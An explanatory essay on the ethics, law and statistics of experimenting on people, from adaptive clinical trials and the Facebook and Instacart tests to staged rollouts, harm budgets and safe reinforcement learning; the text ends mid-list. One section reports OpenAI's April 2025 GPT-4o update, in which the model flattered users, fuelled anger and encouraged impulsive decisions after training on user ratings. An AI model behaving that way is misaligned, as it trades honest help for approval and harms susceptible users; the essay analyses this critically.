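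Doctors can also lose their neutrality without seeing any results. If most new patients are assigned to one treatment, staff may guess that it is working better. In a COVID-19 trial of remdesivir, an interim analysis found that patients on the drug recovered 31% faster, and the US agency in charge offered the drug to the placebo group. Critics attacked the decision, but Chien and colleagues defend it, arguing that the drug was by then clearly better than the placebo. However, patients who switched could no longer serve as a comparison group.

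### Equal chances and unequal harm

An adaptive trial favours people who join later, because they have a better chance of getting the better treatment. Chien and colleagues describe this as an unfair distribution of risk. A patient with a slowly progressing disease might be able to wait to join, but one who is acutely ill cannot.

A lottery with fixed odds gives everyone the same chance of receiving a treatment, but not the same chance of being hurt by it. Suppose a drug raises the risk of serious bleeding by 1 percentage point in most patients and by 10 points in frail ones. If everyone has a 50% chance of receiving the drug, entering the lottery adds 0.5 points of risk for most patients and 5 points for the frail.

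Excluding frail patients from a trial protects them from its risks but leaves doctors without evidence on how to treat them. Chien and colleagues cite the heart disease trials that inform coverage decisions by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Trial participants averaged 60 years old and 75% were men, while Medicare's members averaged 75 years old and 48% were men. Shifting the burden of experimentation between groups, as the Nash solution does with group regret, raises the same difficulty, because the people spared the trials may also lose the evidence those trials would have produced about them.

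### Consent and small risks

The Belmont Report bases consent on respect for persons and requires that people have the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. It lets researchers withhold information only if the study could not work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. Ticking a box to accept a website's terms of service rarely meets the requirements for consent, and most users of feeds and online shops don't know that they are in a trial.

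Adaptive systems make consent harder still, because researchers would have to tell people that their chances of getting a given treatment depend on results that don't exist yet. Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016) that experiments run by autonomous systems pose risks that were overlooked in the public controversies over platform experiments, and that some common safeguards work poorly against them. For example, an ethics committee normally approves a list of treatments and a plan for assigning them. If a bandit algorithm chooses among thousands of actions and changes its assignments every hour, the committee can approve only the rules the algorithm follows.

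An operator also can't decide for people that a risk is acceptable, since people differ widely in the risks they will take. Many people would refuse a treatment that stopped Alzheimer's disease at a mild stage if it carried a more than 30% chance of death or severe disability within a year, but Chien and colleagues mention a survey in which older Americans would accept that risk.

Asking for consent can make a trial less representative, because some patients dislike randomisation and refuse to take part, so the volunteers may differ from everyone else. Participants also cannot consent on behalf of other people the trial affects. In the French job-placement trial, job seekers outside the programme could lose work to those inside it.

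A small risk can excuse the lack of consent, but only up to a point. If a test seriously harms one person in 100,000, the risk to each user looks negligible, but a test on a million users seriously harms about ten.

### A lottery that takes preferences into account

One way to respect participants is to ask what they want. Chien and colleagues describe a proposal by Brewin and Bradley to give patients the treatment they prefer and randomise only those with no preference. But people who choose counselling, for example, may differ from people who decline it, so a difference in recovery between the two groups may have nothing to do with the counselling.

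Yusuke Narita's *Incorporating Ethics and Welfare into Randomized Experiments* (2021) proposes assigning treatments by a lottery in which the odds differ between participants. Each participant receives the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of receiving the available treatments. Popular treatments cost more, and a treatment costs less for people it is predicted to help more, based on earlier evidence. The experimenter sets prices so that demand matches the number of places, then mixes the resulting chances with an ordinary lottery so that nobody's chance of any treatment is close to zero.

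Suppose there are 100 patients, with 50 places on treatment A and 50 on treatment B. Sixty prefer A, 40 prefer B, and the predicted benefits are the same for everyone. At first, those who prefer B are certain to get it, and those who prefer A have a five-in-six chance of getting it. These chances are then mixed with an ordinary lottery, which gives everyone a 50% chance of each treatment. If the lottery gets a weight of 20%, the chance of receiving the preferred treatment is 90% for those who prefer B and 77% for those who prefer A.

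| | Receive A | Receive B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients who prefer A | 46 | 14 |
| 40 patients who prefer B | 4 | 36 |

82 patients receive the treatment they wanted, compared with an average of 50 in an equal lottery. Patients with the same preference are still assigned at random, so comparing A with B within each row gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. The estimate is less precise because one of the four cells contains only four people, which makes the standard error in this example about 40% larger than in an equal lottery.

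Narita simulated the design with data from a water-cleaning experiment in Kenya. The design raised participants' predicted well-being and estimated the effects about as precisely as a standard trial would have. It doesn't remove the need for consent, and it works only if participants know enough about the treatments to have a preference. It also has no obvious use in a price test, where everyone prefers the lower price.

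### Trials and untested launches

A company or ministry can avoid all these objections by skipping the trial and applying the new policy to everyone. This exposes more people to the policy and makes its effect harder to measure, but it often attracts less criticism.

In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues found that people often rated an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than either policy on its own. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine subject areas, and participants' education and scientific literacy made no difference. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the list printed on doctors' badges, some that the director had posters put up in the treatment rooms, and some that the director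 randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better.

Some participants seemed to think that an experiment needs consent while a universal policy does not, and some seemed to think that experts should already know the answer. Neither belief fully explained the result.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019) that the pattern could appear even if nobody objects to experiments as such. Suppose half of the public rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5, but an experiment comparing them gets a 2 from everyone if people rate it by the policy they like less. The experiment scores lower only because each person dislikes one of the policies.

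*Critical Condition* reports surveys in which people judged either a company's policy changes or experiments testing those changes. When people found every policy acceptable, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they disliked the experiment less than that policy.

Settling the dispute requires having the same person rate both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues did this in 2020, in five studies with 1,955 participants, and found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies it compared. So some people do object to the experiment itself, but averages from separate groups can exaggerate how many.

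These surveys measure attitudes, and a majority can be mistaken about what is right. The comparison with an untested launch is a strong defence of a trial if the operator would otherwise have imposed one of the same options on everyone. It does not justify a trial of an option that nobody would have launched. It also leaves out alternatives that the operator often had, such as asking for consent or releasing the policy in stages.

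### Facebook's emotion study

In January 2012 Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For some users, the software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. Each time the feed loaded, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

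People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Removing negative posts had the opposite effects.

Facebook's experiment addressed a real uncertainty, because some people had suspected that friends' good news makes users feel worse about their own lives. Later users might also have benefited from a feed that took account of the result. The average effect was tiny, although a few people could have been affected more. Facebook chose users at random by account number, and the paper describes no screening for people with depression.

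Consent was the weakest point. The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal research rules. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its review process did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment.

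Facebook could have made either change for all its users without publishing anything, and few people would have known. This is a good reply to anyone who would have accepted the change but objects to the test. It is less convincing for the group that saw fewer positive posts, because Facebook may never have wanted to make that change for everyone. Telling users about the experiment afterward would not have affected the results.

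### Instacart's price tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the investigation that exposed Instacart's tests. In September 2025, volunteers in five sessions put the same 18 to 20 items into their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Three sessions used Safeway stores and two used Target stores. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 submitted complete and correct records.

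About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total. Some tests varied the apparent discount instead of the price. Everyone in Seattle could buy a box of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

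Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends. In the published totals, the most expensive basket cost between 4.5% and 8.4% more than the cheapest. A difference of $1,200 would therefore require one family to always get the highest prices and another to always get the lowest. If the groups changed at random from week to week, most of the difference would even out.

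The investigation also can't show whether the tests raised prices overall. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins. If that was the normal price, the other 38% got a discount.

Instacart answered that ten retailers were running short, random tests, that most customers saw the standard price, and that the tests used no personal data. The investigators' results fit that account. They found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender or income, though 193 volunteers are too few to rule out small differences. Unlike Instacart's retail partners, Target had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set its own prices there. Instacart copied Target's public prices and tested how much to add.

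Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes the aftermath. Within two weeks of publication on 9 December, at least 12 members of Congress had written to the company or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and Reuters had reported an FTC investigation. On 22 December Instacart said it was ending its tests of item prices immediately and admitted that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". In January New York's attorney general demanded details of the company's agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

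Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test discounts and promotions, which can have the same effect as testing prices. If a store charges $4.79 for an item and gives a random half of customers 80 cents off, half pay $4.79 and the other half pay $3.99.

The argument for experiments fits this case badly. The tests resolved uncertainty about which prices would earn the retailer more, but shoppers already knew that $3.99 was a better price for them than $4.79 for the same eggs. Instacart advertised its software as raising the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%, so shoppers bore the cost of research that mostly benefited sellers. Although the lottery may have been fair, it placed a heavier burden on poorer shoppers. The $9.59 gap between the Seattle baskets is 2.4% of a $400 weekly income and 0.24% of a $4,000 one.

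A shop may charge everyone $4.79 without asking anybody, as Instacart could fairly say, but shoppers can compare that single price with other shops' prices. A hidden test makes the comparison unreliable. People also care about the inequality itself. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge different users different prices for any reason.

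### The law in the United States

No general American law requires a company to get consent before it tests a product change on its users. The federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, apply mainly to studies that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. Maryland has extended the federal standards to all research on human subjects in the state. Even there, an ordinary product test may not count as research, because the rules define research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge.

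Prices have received much more attention. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026 (*Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, 2026). The table relies mainly on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The New York City entry comes from Kim (2026), *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*.

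| Place | Main rule on prices based on personal data | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, current law | sellers must state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's data | in force since November 2025 |
| Maryland | large food shops and food delivery services may not use it to charge a customer more for untaxed food | in force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | banned for retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must disclose increases | starts 1 July 2027 |
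| New Jersey | banned for groceries and household goods | starts 1 August 2027 |
| New York City | banned online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction | passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | banned for businesses generally | passed by the legislature in June 2026, not yet law |

The state laws and both New York bills allow discounts or loyalty schemes. Uber has argued that the city's ban would still make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers with offers, while the council's speaker says discounts would still be allowed. Customers can sue under New Jersey's law, but in Maryland only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, and a business that corrects a violation within 45 days of a warning avoids a penalty.

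In mid-November, business groups were still urging New York's governor to veto the One Fair Price Act, as Clark (2026) reported in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. Colorado's governor had vetoed a pricing bill in June, according to ICSC, a trade association for shopping centres.

At the federal level, the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that Congress has not given the agency power to ban the practice outright. It argues that where customers expect one price for all, a seller that personalises prices should disclose that it does so, on what basis and with what types of data. A seller that doesn't would probably break the existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. One of its examples is a grocer that charges a customer more for milk after learning that several children live in the household.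 The FTC voted 2–0 in August to seek public comment on the draft, which would not be binding even if finalised. In October the agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James notes that this is a market study, not a finding that any of them broke the law.

Most of these rules would not have stopped the tests that helped to prompt them, because they apply to prices based on personal data and Instacart says its tests assigned customers at random. This could be disputed, since a test that shows a shopper the same price on every visit has to recognise the shopper's account or device. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the One Fair Price Act would cover data traceable to a person or a device, and would require companies to disclose prices that an algorithm changes automatically. A random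 test might fall under either provision, but a court would probably have to decide.

### The law in the European Union

Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers across the European Union to tell customers before they buy if automated decision-making was used to personalise the price. Sellers don't have to reveal what other customers pay. Like most of the American laws, the directive's disclosure rule doesn't cover random prices that use no personal data.

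The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data to set prices or run experiments, but consent is only one of the six it allows. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. This clearly includes refusing someone a loan, but probably not an 80-cent difference in the price of a box of eggs.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on matters such as public health or elections. They must also offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. These duties apply to full launches as well as trials, which partly answers the complaint that untested launches escape scrutiny. But the act doesn't require platforms to tell users they are in an experiment or ask for their consent. The AI Act of 2024 generally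 requires informed consent for testing certain high-risk systems on people before sale, including some systems used in hiring and education. Its list of high-risk systems doesn't include ordinary feed rankers or systems that set grocery prices.

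## Limiting how many people a new policy reaches at once

An operator can make a launch less dangerous by giving the new policy to a small share of units first and enlarging the share in stages. This is called *phased release*. Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for updates. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at the ride-hailing company Uber and give an example schedule:

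| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the new version | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Comparison group | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | none |

Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as crashes and failed logins. If the new version does significantly worse, the software stops the release and alerts the developers. An ordinary statistical test would raise more and more false alarms if it ran every hour, so Uber uses a *sequential test*, which limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks.

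In this example, the share of people who get the new policy grows on dates set in advance. Zhao and colleagues also propose schedules that depend on the results so far, and *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) derives one from an explicit limit on harm.

### The harm budget

Li and colleagues define the loss from a release as the total effect on everyone who has received the new policy, the sum of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over those people. Before the release, the operator chooses a *harm budget* B, the largest total loss it will accept, and δ, the largest probability it will accept of exceeding that budget. With B = 500 and δ = 5%, the total loss must stay at or below 500 with at least 95% probability. Nobody can observe this loss directly, so the algorithm estimates it from the comparison group.

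The method then divides the permitted probability among the stages. If each of T stages has a probability Δ of breaking the budget, given that no earlier stage has, the whole release stays within it with probability (1 − Δ)^T. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T).

For ten stages and δ = 5%, Δ is 0.51% per stage. The operator can also hold back part of the budget for later stages, which helps if developers expect to fix faults along the way.

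The size of each stage follows from Δ. Let e be the best estimate of the average effect per person, s the standard error of that estimate, and v the standard deviation of individual effects. Let q be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to Δ, which is 2.57 for 0.51%. The first stage can include the largest number of people m for which

q × √(s²m² + v²m) − e × m ≤ B.

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the total loss. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in m, which the algorithm can solve without simulation. Later stages use a longer version of the formula that includes the uncertain harm already done. The algorithm never gives the new policy to more than half of a stage's users, because an even split makes the comparison most precise.

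### Why one policy's errors do not average out

The square root in the formula contains two kinds of error. Individual effects vary independently, so good and bad luck partly cancel out, and this part of the error grows only with the square root of m. But if the estimate of the average effect is too high, it is too high for everybody, and this part grows in proportion to m. With s = 0.05 and v = 1, the total varies by √(0.0025m² + m):

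| People who get the policy | Independent error | Shared error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 510 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,010 |

Above 400 people, the shared error dominates. When a single policy chooses treatments for the patients of 10,000 doctors, any mistake in it happens 10,000 times, whereas many of the doctors' mistakes would offset one another if each doctor used their own judgment.

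Leaving out the shared error can make a release far too fast. Suppose the operator expects an average effect of zero and has a budget of 500. The formula allows about 3,700 people in the first stage. Without the shared error, it would allow about 37,900, and the chance of exceeding the budget would be about 40% instead of 0.51%.

Suppose 3,700 people then receive the new policy and another 3,700 serve as the comparison group. Their results reduce the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.016. Under the formula, the next stage can include about 8,600 people if the estimated effect is still zero, about 45,000 if the policy seems to help people by 0.03 each, and still about 3,300 if it seems to harm them by the same amount.

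By then, the new policy has about a 97% chance of being harmful, yet the rule still extends it to thousands more people because some of the harm budget remains. The budget limits the total damage, but an operator also needs a rule like Uber's for stopping a release that is going badly.

### Tests of the method

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each, a budget of 500 and a 5% permitted probability of exceeding it. They ran each setting 5,000 times. In four settings with a constant average effect, including some with yes-or-no outcomes or many extreme values, the release exceeded its budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs. In a fifth setting, where the new version got worse at every stage, the release exceeded its budget in 18.3% of runs. The algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones, so its estimates were always too optimistic in that setting.

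The study also used averages from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, although the individual data had to be simulated for privacy reasons. LinkedIn's staff had planned that release without a harm budget, but their schedule roughly matched the algorithm's when the algorithm kept most of its budget for the later stages.

The LinkedIn figures also show how small real effects can be. The averages for the old and new versions were about 0.2 to 0.4 and never differed by more than 0.0011, while individual outcomes had a standard deviation of about 1.4. LinkedIn would need about 17 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.001, so a small first stage can catch a serious fault but not a slight loss that affects everybody.

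The method assumes no interference, so spillovers can make its estimates of harm wrong. Phased release offers a partial check for spillovers. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) points out that, without interference, the gap between the two groups should stay about the same as the treated share grows. In one test at LinkedIn, the gap changed as the share grew, and interference is a plausible explanation. But the gap can also stay the same when there are spillovers, as in the job-coaching example, where it is 20 points at any level of coverage.

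### Finding a safe dose

Medicine partly inspired phased release, according to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023). Clinical trials also start with few people, and early-phase trials raise the dose in stages. In the traditional *3+3* design, three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial stops raising the dose once two patients at the same level have serious side effects. The *continual reassessment method* instead fits a curve of risk against dose and updates it as results arrive.

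Both designs treat patients as interchangeable, so a dose that is safe on average can be unsafe for one group. Suppose doctors will accept at most a 30% risk of serious side effects, and a dose carries a 10% risk for most patients but a 50% risk for a sensitive group that makes up 15% of participants. The average risk is 16%, well within the limit. A 3+3 trial would move on to a higher dose about 79% of the time, compared with 17% if every participant were sensitive.

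*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a bandit algorithm, SEEDA, that also tries to benefit the participants. It rules out doses that might be too toxic, then chooses the remaining dose that might work best. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients who receive unsafe doses stays below a constant, however long the trial runs. But the safety limit applies to the average risk across patients, so a trial with a 35% limit could give half its patients a 10% risk and the other half a 60% risk. SEEDA also begins by trying every dose once, including the most dangerous.

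Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, object that doctors could not use such a start in practice. Their algorithm, SAFE-T, sets a limit for each group:

1. The first few participants receive the lowest dose, which doctors presume to be safe.
2. For each group, the algorithm estimates the risk of every dose, using results from the other groups as well.
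3. A group can move up only one dose at a time, and only if a pessimistic estimate of that group's risk is within the limit.
4. After this exploration, the algorithm looks for the most effective dose among those that meet the limit.

SAFE-T gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best of three other methods, in 16 of 18 invented scenarios, most with 51 participants in two groups of about equal size. When the sensitive group's share of the participants was varied in one scenario, the 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method gave that group many more unsafe doses than the other group, while SAFE-T kept the rate low for both. No real patients took part, and the method works only if doctors can identify the groups in advance.

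Like an average dose limit, the harm budget can miss large losses to a few people. If most others gain a little, the total can still be a gain, and the algorithm then speeds up the release. An operator could give each group its own budget, but each estimate would then use data from fewer people, which would slow the release. Li and colleagues also describe a version that lets the operator choose a different measure of harm, such as the worst effect across several business metrics.

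### Conservative bandits

A phased release usually introduces one new policy. A bandit algorithm may try many actions and keep exploring indefinitely, so a fixed budget would eventually run out. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, instead let the permitted loss grow with what the operator would have earned anyway. They imagine a company that wants to improve its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue. If the current design, or default, earns an average of μ₀ per round, the algorithm must satisfy

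total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

in every round t, where α is the fraction the company can afford to lose.

Suppose the default design earns $0.50 per visitor and α is 10%, so the company needs to earn at least 45 cents per visitor on average. Each visitor who sees the default adds 5 cents to a reserve for testing new designs. A new design might earn nothing, so showing it to one visitor puts 45 cents at risk. The algorithm can therefore show an unknown design to one visitor after nine have seen the default. Once the data show that the new design earns at least 45 cents per visitor, the company can use it without drawing on the reserve.

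Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the design with the highest upper confidence bound, as a standard bandit algorithm would. It then checks whether the company would still meet the constraint if every estimate were at its pessimistic end. If not, the visitor sees the default. A simpler method would use only the default until the savings covered the worst possible losses, then explore freely. In this example, that could multiply the worst-case regret by about 20. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount, and Wu and colleagues prove that some such addition is unavoidable.

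*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to decisions that use information about each person. The constraint still applies to the operator's total reward, not to each person's outcome. A health service that replaced its default treatment under a 10% limit could meet the constraint even if a tenth of its patients, all from one group, got no benefit.

### How often to replace a policy

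A system that retrains every week raises the same question repeatedly, because each new version may be worse than the last. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, set a budget for the expected number of updates that make the policy worse. Suppose a policy improves by an average of 1 unit a week as data accumulate, with random variation of 2 units a week. In their model, the results over 48 weeks would be:

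| Time between updates | Chance that an update is worse | Number of updates | Expected number worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 31% | 48 | 14.8 |
| 4 weeks | 16% | 12 | 1.9 |
| 16 weeks | 2.3% | 3 | 0.07 |

Waiting longer between updates makes bad updates rarer, but people spend more time with an outdated policy. Zhou and colleagues estimate both effects from past training runs and choose update dates that give the best average performance within the budget. In tests that included data from a large stroke trial, their schedules did better than updating at fixed intervals. But every bad update counts the same toward the budget, however bad it is, and an update that harms a minority is still classed as safe if the average improves.

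### Harms that a small, short trial misses

All these methods depend on the harm appearing in the data before the policy reaches everyone, and rare harms may not appear by then. If a policy seriously injures one person in 100,000 and 10,000 people receive it first, there is a 90% chance that none of them is injured. An operator who sees no injuries among those 10,000 can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, or 300 injuries among a million users.

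A gradual release can also miss slow harms. If a new feed takes two months to affect users' sleep, a release completed over five days will reach everyone long before the first signs appear, leaving no comparison group. An operator can keep a random 2% of users on the old version for several months, which makes slow harms measurable but does not stop them from reaching the other 98%.

Some harms appear only when a policy reaches many people. In the earlier example of angry and calm posts, writers had no reason to change what they posted until a third of users had the new ranking. Releasing it to 1%, then 5%, then 20% of users would give no warning that writers would change their posts.

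Operators can use larger stages to detect rare harms, but this exposes more people to the new policy. Harms that develop slowly call for longer stages, which delay policies that help. Whatever the schedule, an operator cannot detect a harm it does not measure, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

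The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before the release:

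| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | none in the launch process |

OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

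A harm budget would probably not have prevented this. If OpenAI had measured harm by users' ratings, the trial would have shown a gain, and the algorithm would have allowed a faster release. The trial and part of the training relied on the same kind of feedback, so the trial was poorly suited to finding a fault that this feedback rewarded. In the earlier chatbot example with invented approval rates, encouraging harmful behaviour in susceptible users also raised average approval.

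A slower release might still have limited the damage. The problem became clear within two days of the full release, so a week-long release to 10% of users might have revealed it while exposing about 50 million weekly users instead of 500 million. That would have worked only if OpenAI had paid attention to what users wrote as well as to their ratings.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a launch even when user trials look good and the only evidence against it is testers' judgment. That promise addresses the decision that went wrong in April more directly than another metric would.

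Another planned change was to let users opt in to testing some updates and comment on them before launch. Volunteers can describe problems that a rating does not capture. But they may include few of the people most easily harmed by flattery, so their approval would be weak evidence that an update is safe for that group.

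## Safety guarantees when the population splits into independent cells

A harm budget treats each person as having one outcome, which the new policy makes better or worse. But a feed acts on the same people day after day, and one that does no harm this week may push some users towards extreme views over several months. To rule this out in advance, an operator needs a model of how people change under a policy. A joint model of the whole population would be too large to learn, so researchers look for ways to break it into small parts.

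### Factored MDPs

A *factored MDP* is a Markov decision process whose state is a list of variables, each depending on only a few others. *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs* (Talebi, Jonsson and Maillard, 2021) calls the variables that affect a given variable's next value its *scope*. Given the current state and action, the variables change independently, so the probability of the next state is the product of the probabilities of the variables' next values.

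In one of their examples, the state has four variables with three possible values each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 joint states. Variable 1's next value depends on variables 1 and 2, variable 2's on variables 2, 3 and 4, variable 3's only on itself, and variable 4's on variables 2 and 3. For each action, a joint model needs 81 rows of 80 probabilities, or 6,480 numbers. (The last probability in a row follows from the others.) The factored model needs 9 + 27 + 3 + 9 = 48 rows of two probabilities, or 96 numbers. The algorithm also observes all four variables at each step.

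The operator normally has to know the scopes beforehand to get this saving. In 2021, Talebi and colleagues knew of only one algorithm with a proven limit on its regret that could learn the scopes from data.

### Cells and regulators

Åslund and Lomuscio propose a stricter model for populations, the *cellular MDP*. Each person is a *cell*, whose next state depends only on its own state and the action taken on it. All cells also follow the same transition function p, so for n cells

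P(next joint state) = p(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) × … × p(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ),

where sᵢ is the current state of cell i, aᵢ is the action taken on it and sᵢ′ is its next state. If children respond differently from adults, the designer can make age part of the state. This keeps the formula valid but increases the number of states to learn about.

Suppose three cells each have five states and two actions. Together they have 5³ = 125 joint states and 2³ = 8 joint actions, or 1,000 joint state-action pairs.

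| Model | State-action pairs to learn | Observations per step | Average wait between observations of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint model | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 steps |
| Separate cells | 30 | 3 | 10 steps |
| Cells with shared dynamics | 10 | 3 | 3.3 steps |

The last column assumes that all pairs come up equally often. With 20 cells, the joint model would have 10²⁰ pairs, while the model with shared dynamics would still have ten, and each would come up twice per step.

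Every cell belongs to the class "all", and the designer can define other classes, such as children, pregnant women or people who have consented to a trial. In farming research, a cell could be a plot of land separated from the others by water or distance.

A *regulator* is a source of reports about harm. It belongs to one cell and can report that its own cell or another is safe or unsafe, or stay silent. The probability of each report depends on the states of both the regulator's cell and the cell it reports on. On a social network, a regulator could be a moderator, who is also a cell because they use the platform. Silence carries no information about safety, and a cell without a regulator counts as having one that is always silent.

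The operator knows the states, the actions, the rewards and each cell's classes. It does not know how people respond to actions or which states the regulators will report. It can, however, rely on three assumptions:

- *Cellular independence*: the product formula above holds.
- *Consistent regulators*: if one regulator might report a state as safe, no other regulator will ever report it as unsafe.
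- *Safe initial policy*: the operator already has a policy under which no cell can reach a state that a regulator would report as unsafe.

Åslund and Lomuscio call the second assumption strong, and moderators often disagree about what is harmful. The third assumption is plausible in medicine, where doctors usually have a standard treatment. For a feed, they suggest the initial policy could be a model trained on examples, but such training does not prove that the model is safe.

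Read literally, the paper's formal definition counts a state as "unsafe" only if every regulator might report it, so a single cell without a regulator would make every state safe. This is probably a slip, because the rest of the paper makes sense only if one possible report is enough to make a state unsafe.

### How to write a safety rule

Medical regulators limit how many people can take part in an early trial, restrict who they can be, and set how long researchers must wait for side effects. Åslund and Lomuscio express such limits in a version of *probabilistic computation tree logic*, a notation for statements about the probability of future events. They write "at least j cells of class g are unsafe" as №g ≥ j. A circle means "at the next step", two circles mean "two steps from now", and brackets followed by ≤ q mean that the statement inside them has probability at most q.

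| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [○○(№all ≥ 1)] ≤ 0.5 | the chance that any cell is unsafe two steps from now is at most one half |
| [○○(№children ≥ 1)] ≤ 0 | no child can be unsafe two steps from now |
| [○(№all ≥ 4)] ≤ 0 | at most three cells can be unsafe at the next step |

Åslund and Lomuscio use the first rule in their simulations. It gives weak protection because it counts three unsafe cells the same as one. A policy that left all three cells safe half the time and all three unsafe the other half could satisfy it.

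A rule also has to leave room for learning. An untried action might harm everyone who receives it, so a cautious operator who has to keep the risk of any harm below one half can't try it even on one person. But the third rule in the table would let the operator try it on three people, whatever its risk, as long as everyone else stayed on a safe policy. Since all cells follow the same dynamics, those three people would provide evidence about the whole population.

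### PE-UCRL step by step

Åslund and Lomuscio's algorithm is called PE-UCRL, for "pilot experimentation" and "upper confidence reinforcement learning". It extends UCRL2, a standard algorithm that keeps a set of all the models consistent with the data so far and follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable of them. PE-UCRL works as follows:

1. It starts with the safe initial policy in every cell.
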